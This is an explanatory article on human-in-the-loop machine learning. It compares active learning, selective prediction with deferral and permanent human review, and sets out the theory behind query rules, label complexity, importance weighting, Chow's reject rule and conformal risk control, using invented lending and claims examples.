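# Human-in-the-loop designs for learning systems: active learning, selective prediction and permanent human review

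## Three ways a person can take part in a learning system

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people and a trained model share the work of making decisions. The model might estimate whether a loan applicant will repay, whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a benefit claim needs further checking. It will get some of these wrong, and a person can help in three ways. In active learning, the person labels chosen examples, which developers use to train a better model. In selective prediction, the person decides the cases on which the model abstains. In permanent human review, the person examines every case before any decision takes effect, for as long as the system runs.

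Writers in the field use "human in the loop" for all of these. The FDA, the US regulator of medical products, combines two of them in its glossary, where people interact with a model so that it improves over time and verify predictions the model is uncertain about. In machine-learning research, the phrase tends to refer to labelling. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes the typical arrangement as treating people either as labelling oracles or as a source of domain knowledge. A lawyer or hospital manager would probably take the phrase to mean someone with the power to stop a bad decision.

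### Models, labels and thresholds

A model, roughly as the FDA defines it, is a mathematical construct that turns input data into a prediction. For example, a lender's model uses the income, debts and payment history in an application to estimate whether the applicant will repay. Developers collect past cases with the right answer, or label, for each one. An algorithm then trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels, so nobody writes the rule by hand. A label can come from a person, such as a radiologist marking a scan, or from a later event, such as a borrower defaulting.

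Many models output a number between 0 and 1, where numbers closer to either end indicate higher confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from the FDA, when a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 of every 100 patients with that prediction have the disease. Training does not guarantee good calibration, and a badly calibrated model can give wrong predictions with high confidence.

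Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a model's score into a decision. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* stresses that a human chooses this value and that training does not produce it. In its example, a patient has a score of 0.95, and the system diagnoses the disease because the threshold is 0.94. A year later the threshold is 0.97, and the same patient with the same score is diagnosed as not having the disease.

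Retraining means running the training again with labels collected since the last run. A locked model's parameters stay fixed in use, so until someone retrains it, it gives the same output for the same input, no matter how many of its decisions a reviewer has overturned.

### Active learning: the answer changes later decisions

Labelling data can take a long time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that a trained linguist needs nearly seven hours to mark the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio. Active learning is an attempt to use fewer labels by carefully choosing which examples to label.

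Developers start with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled cases. They train a first model on the labelled set and use it to score the pool. They then use a query rule to choose which cases a person will label next. One such rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the cases the model is least certain about. The developers add the new labels to the training set and train again, repeating the cycle until they decide to stop.

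Settles illustrates the gain with 400 artificial points in two overlapping clusters. A simple classifier reached 70% accuracy after training on 30 points drawn at random, and 90% after training on 30 picked by uncertainty sampling. On a more realistic task, telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 new labels was 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling. These illustrations don't show how much labeling the method saves on messier data or with annotators who make mistakes.

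Annotators sometimes give wrong answers, and the questions put to them sometimes make no sense, although the literature's term for an annotator, "oracle", presumes otherwise. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people label images of handwritten characters that the learning system had generated. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. Drawing the queries from a pool of real cases avoids this problem.

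An annotator's answer affects decisions only through the next model, which takes time to train. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) asked practitioners in language processing how long their annotators had to wait between rounds, since a new model usually has to finish training before it can select the next batch. If a lender's reviewer labels an old application "should have been refused", the applicant keeps the loan, and later applicants are assessed by a slightly different model.

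In some tasks, however, a label both trains the model and decides the case being labeled. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations* (2026) applies active learning to screening articles for a systematic review, a study that gathers the published evidence on a question. An expert marks each queried article as relevant or irrelevant, which also determines whether the review includes it.

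### Selective prediction: the answer changes the deferred case

An ordinary model answers every time, even on an input unlike anything in its training data. Selective prediction lets it abstain. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, find the idea already in work of 1970 and describe such a system as a predictor *h*, which proposes an answer, joined to a rejector, which either lets the answer through or withholds it. In a simple version the rejector compares a confidence score *c(x)* for the case *x* with a threshold τ:

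$$m(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Coverage is the share of all cases that pass the threshold τ, and selective risk is the model's error rate on these accepted cases. Raising τ lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk, provided that the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains two ways to set the threshold. An organisation can fix the coverage and minimise the risk, which suits a lender with staff for exactly 1,000 files. Or it can fix the highest risk it will tolerate and maximise the coverage, which suits a clinic with a limit on errors.

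Collecting more labels may remove the need for a model to abstain in some cases, but not in others. A model can be unreliable because a case is unlike its training data, and Hendrickx and colleagues call abstention on such cases novelty rejection. More labels may help there. They may not help with what the same authors call ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot distinguish between the possible answers. The input may lack the information needed to separate them, as when two loan applicants submit identical forms but only one repays. The model may also be too simple, for example if it can only draw a straight line where the true boundary curves.

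A person who takes over the cases of the two identical-looking applicants adds something only by finding out what the form leaves out, perhaps by telephone. In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) allow for this in their mathematical model, where the human decider uses both the features of the case and expertise outside the machine's inputs.

Deferral passes a case to a person to decide, whereas abstention alone leaves the applicant without an answer. In the scheme of Punzi and colleagues, an "orchestrator" assigns each case to the machine or the human, and whichever receives it decides it alone. Learning to defer trains that assignment on the reviewer's errors as well as the model's, to avoid sending people the cases they are worst at. The reviewer's answer settles only the deferred case. It does not change the model or correct the cases the model decided itself, including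 any it got wrong with high confidence.

### Permanent human review: the answer can change every case

Punzi and colleagues call the simplest hybrid design "human overseeing", in which the machine makes a prediction and a person accepts it or substitutes their own. In their example, an online forum moderator receives a message with the model's prediction of whether it is hate speech, and agrees or disagrees. Permanent human review applies this arrangement to every case indefinitely, so improving the model does not reduce the number of cases the reviewer has to check.

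Permanent human review is the only one of the three designs in which a person sees the model's confident errors before they take effect. It also takes by far the most human time. Reviewers normally start from the machine's answer, which raises concern about automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when evidence in front of them contradicts it. Only experiments with real people can show how many errors reviewers catch under these conditions.

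### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting human roles by what would happen without the person. A person is *in* the loop if the decision process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

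The line falls between two adjacent levels of an influential older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux hold that these levels differ in kind. If the human falls ill, the level 5 system stops, but the level 6 system keeps acting unchecked.

Permanent human review is a gate. It remains one when the reviewer clicks "approve" without reading, because Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a necessary link however routine it is. So the fact that a person stands at the gate is no evidence of care. They reserve "human oversight" for a corrective role whose holder is prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene. A rubber-stamping approver, on that account, is in the loop and oversees nothing. (Statutes have their own uses of these words.)

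Selective prediction fits these categories only when accepted and deferred cases are considered separately. Baum and Laux point out that the category depends on how one delimits the process. For example, a driver may be a gate for lane changes and a switch for the choice of route in the same car. A system that defers some cases meets neither definition as a whole, because it decides accepted cases without human help but produces no decision on deferred cases until a person acts. The reviewer is a gate for the deferred cases and has no role in the accepted ones, unless the organisation adds some power to inspect or recall them.

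Baum and Laux begin with an active-learning annotator and a manager who can in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Computer scientists have called both of them humans in the loop, but the manager can change the decision about the current candidate, while the annotator may have no influence on it. When a person reviews past decisions and triggers retraining, Baum and Laux call the intervention asynchronous, because it affects future decisions but cannot change the one already made. The annotator does have some control over training, which stalls without labels, but this does not help an applicant whom the current model has just rejected.

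A person also takes part by setting the threshold τ, which in selective prediction determines which cases reviewers see. Baum and Laux describe anticipatory control, in which a person sets bounds on the system's behaviour before it operates and revises them after inspecting the results. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) includes uncertainty thresholds and triggered hand-offs among the conditions a person can set in advance to determine when live intervention begins. The paper is about software agents, which in its running example handle dozens of items of correspondence an hour, so requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of delegating.

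### An invented lender

This example and its numbers are invented. A lender has 10,000 applications to decide, and its model gets 800 of them wrong. Suppose an all-knowing auditor can count the errors, and each error is equally bad.

With active learning, reviewers label 1,000 cases for retraining. The model still decides every current application, so all 800 errors stand.

With selective prediction, the lender defers the 1,000 least confident cases to reviewers. These include 400 of the model's errors. The model decides the other 9,000 cases and makes 400 errors, so its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is about 4.4%. The reviewers err on 5% of the deferred cases, which adds 50 errors.

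With permanent human review, reviewers see all 10,000 decisions. They catch 40% of the model's 800 errors and miss 480. They also wrongly reverse 1% of its 9,200 correct decisions, which adds 92 errors.

| Design | Cases a person handles | Errors on the current 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 1,000 | 800 |
| Selective prediction with deferral | 1,000 | 400 + 50 = 450 |
| Permanent human review | 10,000 | 480 + 92 = 572 |

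Deferral leaves fewer errors than permanent review with a tenth of the reviewing load, but fairly modest changes to the inputs reverse the order. The example assumes that half of the model's errors fall in the least confident tenth of cases. If that tenth contained 278 errors, deferral and permanent review would each leave 572. If the confidence scores carried no information, it would contain about 80, and deferral would leave 770. Permanent review does better than deferral once reviewers catch a little over 55% of the model's errors. It becomes worse than no review if they wrongly reverse more than about 3.5% of the correct decisions.

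The example also assumes that reviewers do worse when the hard cases reach them scattered among 9,000 others with the model's answer attached. Reviewers who make only 50 errors on the 1,000 deferred cases must have corrected at least 350 of the model's 400 errors there, which is already 44% of all 800. Yet under permanent review the same people catch only 40%. The assumption may well be correct, but it needs evidence.

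Comparing the two methods on a single batch understates the benefit of active learning, which comes later. Suppose the 1,000 labels halved the model's error rate. Each later batch of 10,000 would then contain 400 errors, compared with 450 under deferral, and the two methods' total errors would be equal after eight batches, with no further labelling after the first. If the labels only reduced errors to 700 per batch, deferral would always have the lower total.

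So the ranking depends on how well confidence scores identify errors, how well people perform in each role and how much a label improves the next model. Estimating these requires evidence about real models and reviewers.

The lender can combine these designs. Reviewers' decisions on deferred cases can serve as labels for the next round of training, and so can the corrections that permanent reviewers make. People can also check a random sample of accepted cases to estimate the selective risk, which deferral alone does not reveal. But combining the designs creates a conflict over reviewers' time, because the cases that most need a human decision today may not be the ones whose labels improve the model most. For example, a telephone call may settle what to do with each of the two applicants who look identical on the form, but labelling a thousand more such pairs would still not let the model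 tell them apart.

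## What theory proves about active learning

Labeling some cases improves the next model more than labeling others. Theorists study this through label complexity, the number of labels a learner needs to bring its model's error down to a chosen level with a chosen confidence. They compare active learning, in which the learner chooses the cases people label, with passive learning, in which the cases are drawn at random. On a few simple problems, active learning eliminates almost all of the labels that passive learning needs. Much of the theory since the 1990s concerns why the reduction is usually smaller.

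### Query rules

The active-learning loop starts from a small labelled set, the seed, and in each round the query rule selects a batch of cases for an annotator to label. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) found batch sizes from one case to 10,000 in earlier experiments. Developers can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when further labels no longer help, though few of those experiments checked for that point.

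Lewis and Gale proposed uncertainty sampling in 1994. When a case has more than two possible answers, "least certain" can mean several things. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the model's probabilities for the possible answers, from the largest down. Three common scores are:

$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - p_1 \qquad \text{margin} = p_1 - p_2 \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The learner queries the case with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. Suppose a model sorts benefit claims into "pay", "refuse" and "investigate", and gives these invented probabilities:

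| Claim | Pay | Refuse | Investigate | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.05** | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.50** |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 | **0.54** | 0.08 | 1.47 |

For claim 1, the least-confidence score is 1 − 0.50, the margin is 0.50 − 0.45, and the entropy is 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.05 × 4.32. Each rule picks a different claim. Margin sampling picks claim 1 because its top two answers are nearly tied. Entropy sampling picks claim 2 because its probability is spread over all three answers. When there are only two possible answers, the rules always pick the same case, the one whose probability is closest to one half.

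These scores all depend on one model's probabilities. Query by committee instead trains several models, for example on different random portions of the labelled set, and queries the cases on which they disagree most. With ten models, a claim that splits them five to five would go to the annotator before a claim that splits them nine to one.

When cases are labelled in batches, the hundred most uncertain may be near copies of each other, so labelling one would be almost as good as labelling them all. Diversity sampling addresses this by spreading the batch across the pool, for instance by grouping similar cases and taking one from each group.

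### Seven labels instead of three hundred

Suppose a lender spaces applicants evenly along a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone above an unknown threshold repays and everyone below it defaults. The lender wants to locate the threshold to within 0.01. Binary search starts with the applicant in the middle. If that applicant repays, the threshold is lower, and if the applicant defaults, it is higher, so each label halves the interval that contains the threshold. After seven labels the interval is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008.

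A passive learner could label random applicants and put the threshold at the lowest-ranked one who repays. This threshold is off by more than 0.01 only if no labelled applicant falls in the 0.01 just above the true threshold. With *n* labels, the probability of that is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 labels. To reduce the error to 0.001, binary search needs 10 labels and random sampling about 3,000. In general, if the lender will accept an error of ε, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε for passive learning and log(1/ε) for binary search.

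With binary search, the lender still needs many applicants but has to label only a few of them. It can draw 299 unlabelled applicants, sort them and search for the point where defaults turn into repayments. This takes at most nine labels, and the lender can infer the rest.

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, extended the idea beyond a line. Their learner, now known as CAL after their initials, keeps every rule that fits all the labels so far and queries only cases on which those rules disagree. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* calls the part of the input space where they disagree the region of uncertainty. (Selective sampling is unrelated to selective prediction.) On the lender's scale, this region is the gap between the highest-ranked known defaulter and the lowest-ranked known repayer. CAL assumes that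 some rule in the class fits every label perfectly.

### Problems on which choosing helps less

Now suppose that all fraudulent claims fall within a narrow band of amounts, which contains 1% of claims and could lie anywhere on the scale. An honest claim rules out only the bands that would have included it, so the learner cannot start a binary search until it has found a fraudulent claim. That can take about 100 evenly spaced queries. After that, five labels at each edge of the band are enough to locate that edge to within about 0.03% of claims.

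*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves that, without noise and for a very broad family of rule classes, any passive algorithm can be turned into an active one that needs asymptotically fewer labels, meaning fewer as the accepted error shrinks towards zero. In the fraud example, the active learner eventually needs far fewer labels than a passive one, but an organisation that can afford only 80 labels may never find the band.

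The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures the difference between the two problems. Take all the rules that differ from the best rule on at most a fraction *r* of cases, and find the share of cases on which any two of these rules disagree:

$$\theta = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{\text{share of cases on which these rules disagree}}{r}$$

For the lender, thresholds within 0.01 of the true one disagree only about the 2% of applicants around it, so θ is 2. For the fraud detector, a rule that misses the true band and flags a sliver of claims somewhere else is wrong on only slightly more than 1% of cases. Since the sliver could be anywhere, such rules disagree about every claim, and θ is about 100. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the coefficient as capturing how many cases have uncertain labels among the plausible rules.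 When θ is large, CAL keeps requesting labels for most of the pool even when its surviving rules are all nearly right.

Computing θ for a real problem requires knowing the best rule and the distribution of cases, although theorists can bound it for some classes. It is hard to bound for neural networks. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves a label bound for a neural version of CAL, but the bound depends on a disagreement coefficient whose full analysis is left to future work.

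Drawing queries from a pool avoids the unrecognisable characters that Baum and Lang's annotators had to label, but the pool may not contain the case the learner most needs. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when this matters for rules that separate two answers with a flat boundary through a fixed point, assuming noise-free labels. Only the direction of a case from that point affects its label. A pool learner needs almost as few labels as one that can invent its queries if no flat surface through the point carries positive probability and every patch of directions, or the patch opposite it, has some chance of containing a case. For each of these two conditions, Sharma constructs distributions that break it and force a pool learner to use about 1/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

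Even when both conditions hold, the learner may have to inspect a huge number of unlabelled cases. In Sharma's construction, this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With three or more inputs, for any limit on unlabelled cases fixed in advance, there is a distribution that meets both conditions but for which the learner again needs about 1/ε labels. This would probably be a problem for a clinic screening for a rare disease, though perhaps not for a lender with a large archive.

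### Noise

Binary search depends on every answer being right. If an annotator errs on one answer in ten, the chance of seven correct answers in a row is 48%, and an error on the first question discards the half of the scale that contains the threshold. When mistakes are independent, several annotators can answer the same question and take a vote. Voting cannot help when the inputs don't determine the outcome, as when only one of the two identical loan applicants repays.

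Let η be the error rate of the best rule in the class, and let ε now be the extra error the developer will accept on top of it. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, prove that for any class of rules there is a distribution on which every active learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels to succeed even half the time. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. The corresponding bound for passive learning is *d*η/ε². With *d* = 10, η = 10% and ε = 1%, and leaving out constants, that means 1,000 labels for active learning and 10,000 for passive. Halving ε quadruples both numbers. Active learning keeps a tenfold advantage but loses the logarithm.

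The proof uses one very common case with an obvious label and several rare cases whose labels are almost random. An active learner saves labels by skipping the common case, but it still needs enough labels on each rare case to tell which answer is slightly more likely, and no query rule can reduce that number.

A lower bound does not guarantee that any algorithm achieves it. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford's A² was the first algorithm to handle arbitrary noise. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes how the disagreement coefficient, θ, determines its worst-case performance. Later general bounds also multiplied their leading term by θ or something like it, so they guaranteed a saving only on some problems. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes that factor. For every class of rules, the leading term of Hanneke's algorithm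 is smaller than passive learning's by a factor proportional to η. This settles a question that had been open for about two decades, but only for the leading term, which dominates when ε is small. The saving also shrinks as the task gets noisier. If the best rule errs on 30% of cases, η contributes only about a threefold reduction, before constants.

### How a query rule can miss a whole group

Noise also affects what the learner sees. Return to the lender's scale, but suppose that no threshold is perfect. In order of rank, the invented applicants fall into four groups:

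| Group | Share of applicants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A (lowest) | 40% | default |
| B | 10% | repay |
| C | 5% | default |
| D (highest) | 45% | repay |

The best threshold lies between A and B. It misclassifies only C, for an error rate of 5%. A threshold between C and D misclassifies B, for an error rate of 10%.

Suppose the seed contains applicants from A and D only, and the first threshold is close to C. Uncertainty sampling selects someone in C, who turns out to default, so the threshold moves up to the gap between C and D. The applicants nearest the threshold are now at the top of C and the bottom of D, and every new label is consistent with the threshold. The learner never selects anyone from B. It has no errors on its labelled cases but a 10% error rate on applicants, and more labels chosen this way will not change that. This need not take much bad luck, since a seed of ten random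 applicants misses B about 35% of the time.

CAL also fails here, because the best threshold is wrong about C and so the first label from C permanently eliminates that threshold. A committee may not help either, since models trained on the same labels can all be confident that B will default. Diversity sampling would probably find B, but only if the similarity measure separates B from its neighbours.

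### Importance weighting and its price

Beygelzimer and colleagues address this sampling bias with importance-weighted active learning, or IWAL. Cases arrive one at a time. For each case *x*ₜ, the learner uses the earlier labels to set a probability *p*ₜ of asking for its label, and then draws at random. If it asks, it gives the labelled case a weight of 1/*p*ₜ. It estimates the error of any rule *h* after *T* cases as

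$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t), y_t)$$

where *Q*ₜ is 1 if the learner asked and 0 if it did not, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Since *Q*ₜ equals 1 with probability *p*ₜ, the ratio *Q*ₜ/*p*ₜ averages 1, and the estimate averages out to the true error rate. The learner can make this correction exactly because, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains, it set the selection probabilities itself.

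Suppose 10,000 applicants arrive, and the learner requests labels for everyone in C and a random tenth of the rest. It collects about 1,450 labels. Around 100 of them come from B, and each counts as ten applicants. The estimated error is about 10% for the threshold between C and D and 5% for the one between A and B, so the learner picks the second, which is better. Plain uncertainty sampling never requests labels from B, so it has none to reweight.

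One drawback is that about 950 of those labels go to applicants outside the learner's highest-priority group. Another is variance. With a one-in-ten chance of a query, the standard deviation of the estimated error from B is about 0.9 percentage points. At one in a hundred it is about 3 points, because only about ten people then represent 1,000. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports more generally that errors from the weighting can become excessively large under strong selection bias.

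Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if *p*ₜ never falls below some minimum *p*, IWAL eventually finds the best rule in the class and needs at most 2/*p*² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. For *p* = 0.1, that is a factor of 200. This is a worst-case bound, and in their tests with that minimum, IWAL used fewer labels than ordinary supervised learning.

They also propose a more economical way to set *p*ₜ. The learner keeps every rule whose weighted error is close to the lowest so far, and *p*ₜ is the largest difference in loss between any two of these rules on the new case. When the loss only counts errors, this means asking whenever the surviving rules disagree, as CAL does, except that one awkward label no longer eliminates a good rule. With high probability the best rule survives throughout. The expected number of queries is at most

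$$4\theta K \left(L^* T + O\!\left(\sqrt{T \ln(|H|T/\delta)}\right)\right)$$

where *L*\* is the lowest achievable loss, |*H*| is the number of rules, δ is the allowed probability of failure and *K* depends on the loss function (it is 1 when the loss counts errors). For the four groups, θ is at most 2 and *L*\* is 5%, so the first term comes to 40% of all applicants. Working through the proof with 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the bound falls below the cost of labelling everyone only after roughly 200,000 applicants. IWAL may well save labels much sooner, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

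IWAL also fits common practice imperfectly. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that corrections like IWAL's suit cases that arrive in a stream, whereas most applications choose from a fixed pool. It also adds evidence to existing doubts about importance weighting in deep learning. Researchers still build on the method. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues adapt it to decide which experts to consult while training a deferral rule.

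### What the guarantees cover

Most theorems that bound error have the same form. If future cases come from the same distribution as the cases the learner drew from, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the final model's average error is at most ε higher than that of the best rule in the class. "Error" here means disagreement with the labels, so if annotators share a prejudice against some applicants, a model that reproduces it counts as accurate.

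A guarantee about average error can be met by a model that is wrong about an entire group. In the lender's example, a learner that meets the guarantee perfectly chooses the threshold between A and B and gets every applicant in C wrong. An allowance of ε = 1% would also permit the model to be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants. Developers can ask for low error in each of several populations, such as the patients of different hospitals, but this is a harder problem. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) notes that when the disagreement coefficient is large, active learning under an existing bound for that problem could need more labels than passive learning.

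The guarantee also covers only the final model's average error on future cases. It does not limit the errors of a model used while annotators are still labelling, or ensure that such a model is right to refuse a particular applicant.

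## What theory proves about abstaining and deferring to a person

An organisation that cannot wait for a better model can have the current one abstain on its riskiest cases. If the organisation can state what errors and reviews cost, a simple rule identifies those cases. Without stated costs, it can still use labelled cases to limit the error rate on the cases the model answers. Both methods need changes if the reviewer can also make mistakes.

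### Chow's rule

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, trace selective prediction back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a review cost *c*, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If the model gives its top answer for case *x* a probability of *p*₁(*x*), then answering costs 1 − *p*₁(*x*) on average and abstaining costs *c*. The model should therefore abstain when

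$$1 - p_1(x) > c$$

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, so no other rule has a lower expected total.

Suppose a lender pays £20 for a review and loses £200 on a wrong decision. Then *c* is 0.10, and the model decides only when it is at least 90% confident. With two possible answers, 1 − *p*₁ never exceeds 0.5. So if a review costs more than half as much as an error, the model should answer every case, even when both answers are equally likely.

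Errors can also differ in cost. If approving a defaulter costs 5, refusing a good applicant costs 1 and a review costs 0.2, then for an applicant whose probability of default is *p*, approving costs 5*p* on average and refusing costs 1 − *p*. Approval is cheapest when *p* is below 0.04 and refusal is cheapest when *p* is above 0.8, so the lender now has two thresholds and sends everyone between them to the reviewer.

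Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also shows how to calculate the error rate from the abstention rate. Suppose the model abstains on 20% of cases when *c* is 0.10 and on 23% when *c* is 0.09. The extra 3% of cases each had a risk of error between 0.09 and 0.10, so abstaining on them lowers the error rate by about 0.29 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without labelled data. The method relies on the model's probabilities being right, so if the model is overconfident, the calculated error rate is too low.

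### Risk-coverage curves

It can be hard to put a price on an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of deciding when a self-driving system should hand control back to the driver. They work with coverage and selective risk instead. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the model accepts the case and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ count errors as before. Then

$$\text{coverage } \phi = E[g(x)] \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(h(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

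A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Here are ten invented cases in order of confidence, with the coverage and selective risk that result if the model accepts that case and all those above it:

| Case | Confidence | Model's answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | **wrong** | 30% | 33% |
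| 4 | 0.93 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.71 | **wrong** | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | **wrong** | 100% | 30% |

Abstaining on the last three cases cuts selective risk from 30% to 14%. Abstaining on more cases raises it, to 33% at 30% coverage, because the confident error on case 3 makes up a larger share of the remaining cases. Selective risk would have been zero at every coverage up to 70% if the confidence scores had ranked the three errors last, and about 30% at every coverage if the scores had carried no information.

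Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.10, the model answers the first five cases and sends the other five to a reviewer. The total loss is 1.5, from five reviews and one error on case 3, which the reviewer never sees. If the model answered all ten cases, the loss would be 3.

Geifman and El-Yaniv drew such curves for image classifiers, using the network's highest output probability as its confidence. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one network had an error rate of about 20% at 87% coverage. Getting the error rate below 10% reduced coverage to 65%, and getting it below 2% reduced coverage to 26%. The trade-off was much better on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where a network's error rate fell from 6.5% on all pictures to 0.9% on the 79% it was most confident about.

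### How held-out labels support a guarantee

A low selective risk on past cases might be luck. To rule this out, Geifman and El-Yaniv set aside labelled cases that played no part in training. Suppose that at some threshold the model accepts *n* of these cases and gets *k* wrong. They calculate an upper bound *b* on the true selective risk, which is the error rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors would be only δ:

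$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

With δ = 5%, it takes 299 accepted cases with no errors to show that selective risk is below 1%. This is the same number as in the lender's random search for a threshold, because the formula is the same. With five errors in 500 accepted cases, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound on selective risk is about 2.1%.

The algorithm then searches for the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. It starts in the middle of the confidence ranking, moves lower if the bound is under the target and higher otherwise, and repeats. Each threshold it tries is another chance to meet the target by luck, so the algorithm divides δ among them. With 1,000 held-out cases it tries ten thresholds, and an error-free run must be 528 cases long instead of 299. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for whichever threshold the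 search ends on.

In their tests, δ was 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1%, about 5,000 held-out pictures were enough to guarantee the target at 79% coverage. The error rate on another 5,000 pictures was 0.92%. None of the error rates they report on fresh pictures exceeded its bound.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove a guarantee with a simpler recipe. Applied to abstention, it counts the held-out cases *k*(τ) that the model would both accept and get wrong at threshold τ, and uses the lowest τ for which

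$$\frac{k(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where *n* is now the number of all held-out cases. With 1,000 of them and α = 2%, the threshold can fall until the model makes 19 accepted errors. The added 1 treats the next case as if it were an error. The proof assumes that the held-out cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next case is then as likely as any of the others to be among the errors, which gives it a probability of at most α of being accepted and wrong.

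This guarantee limits accepted errors as a share of all cases, so selective risk, which is their share of accepted cases, can be higher. If the model accepts only a tenth of all cases, 2% of all cases could be 20% of the accepted ones. Developers can't simply put selective risk into the recipe, because the proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold goes up, and selective risk does rise in the ten invented cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the recipe can miss its target by almost any amount.

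Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, supplies a correction for selective risk. It depends on how far the chosen threshold moves in the confidence ranking when someone deletes one held-out case. If *K* is the largest such move, counted in places, then selective risk is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\, E[K]}{n+1}$$

For α = 10%, 1,000 held-out cases and an average *K* of three places, the extra term is about half a percentage point. *K* tends to be small when the scores rank errors well. In a test on ImageNet with a 90% accuracy target, accuracy was just below the target with the uncorrected threshold and slightly above it with the corrected one. The size of the correction was estimated by resampling the held-out data. Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that this estimate is reliable.

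The conformal guarantees also hold only on average over repeated draws of the held-out cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each polyp's pixels that a model for gut images could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A clinic that calibrates once may prefer Geifman and El-Yaniv's type of bound, which gives lower coverage but fails with a probability the clinic can choose.

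### Bad calibration and changed cases

Bad calibration undermines Chow's rule. If a model claims 95% confidence on cases it gets right only 80% of the time, a lender with *c* = 0.10 will accept its decisions at an expected cost of 0.20 each, when a review would cost 0.10. A threshold chosen from held-out labels is safer, because Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof requires no assumptions about the confidence score. If all the scores are inflated by the same amount, their method selects a higher threshold. If the scores rank cases badly, the bound still holds, but the model may have to abstain on most cases to meet it.

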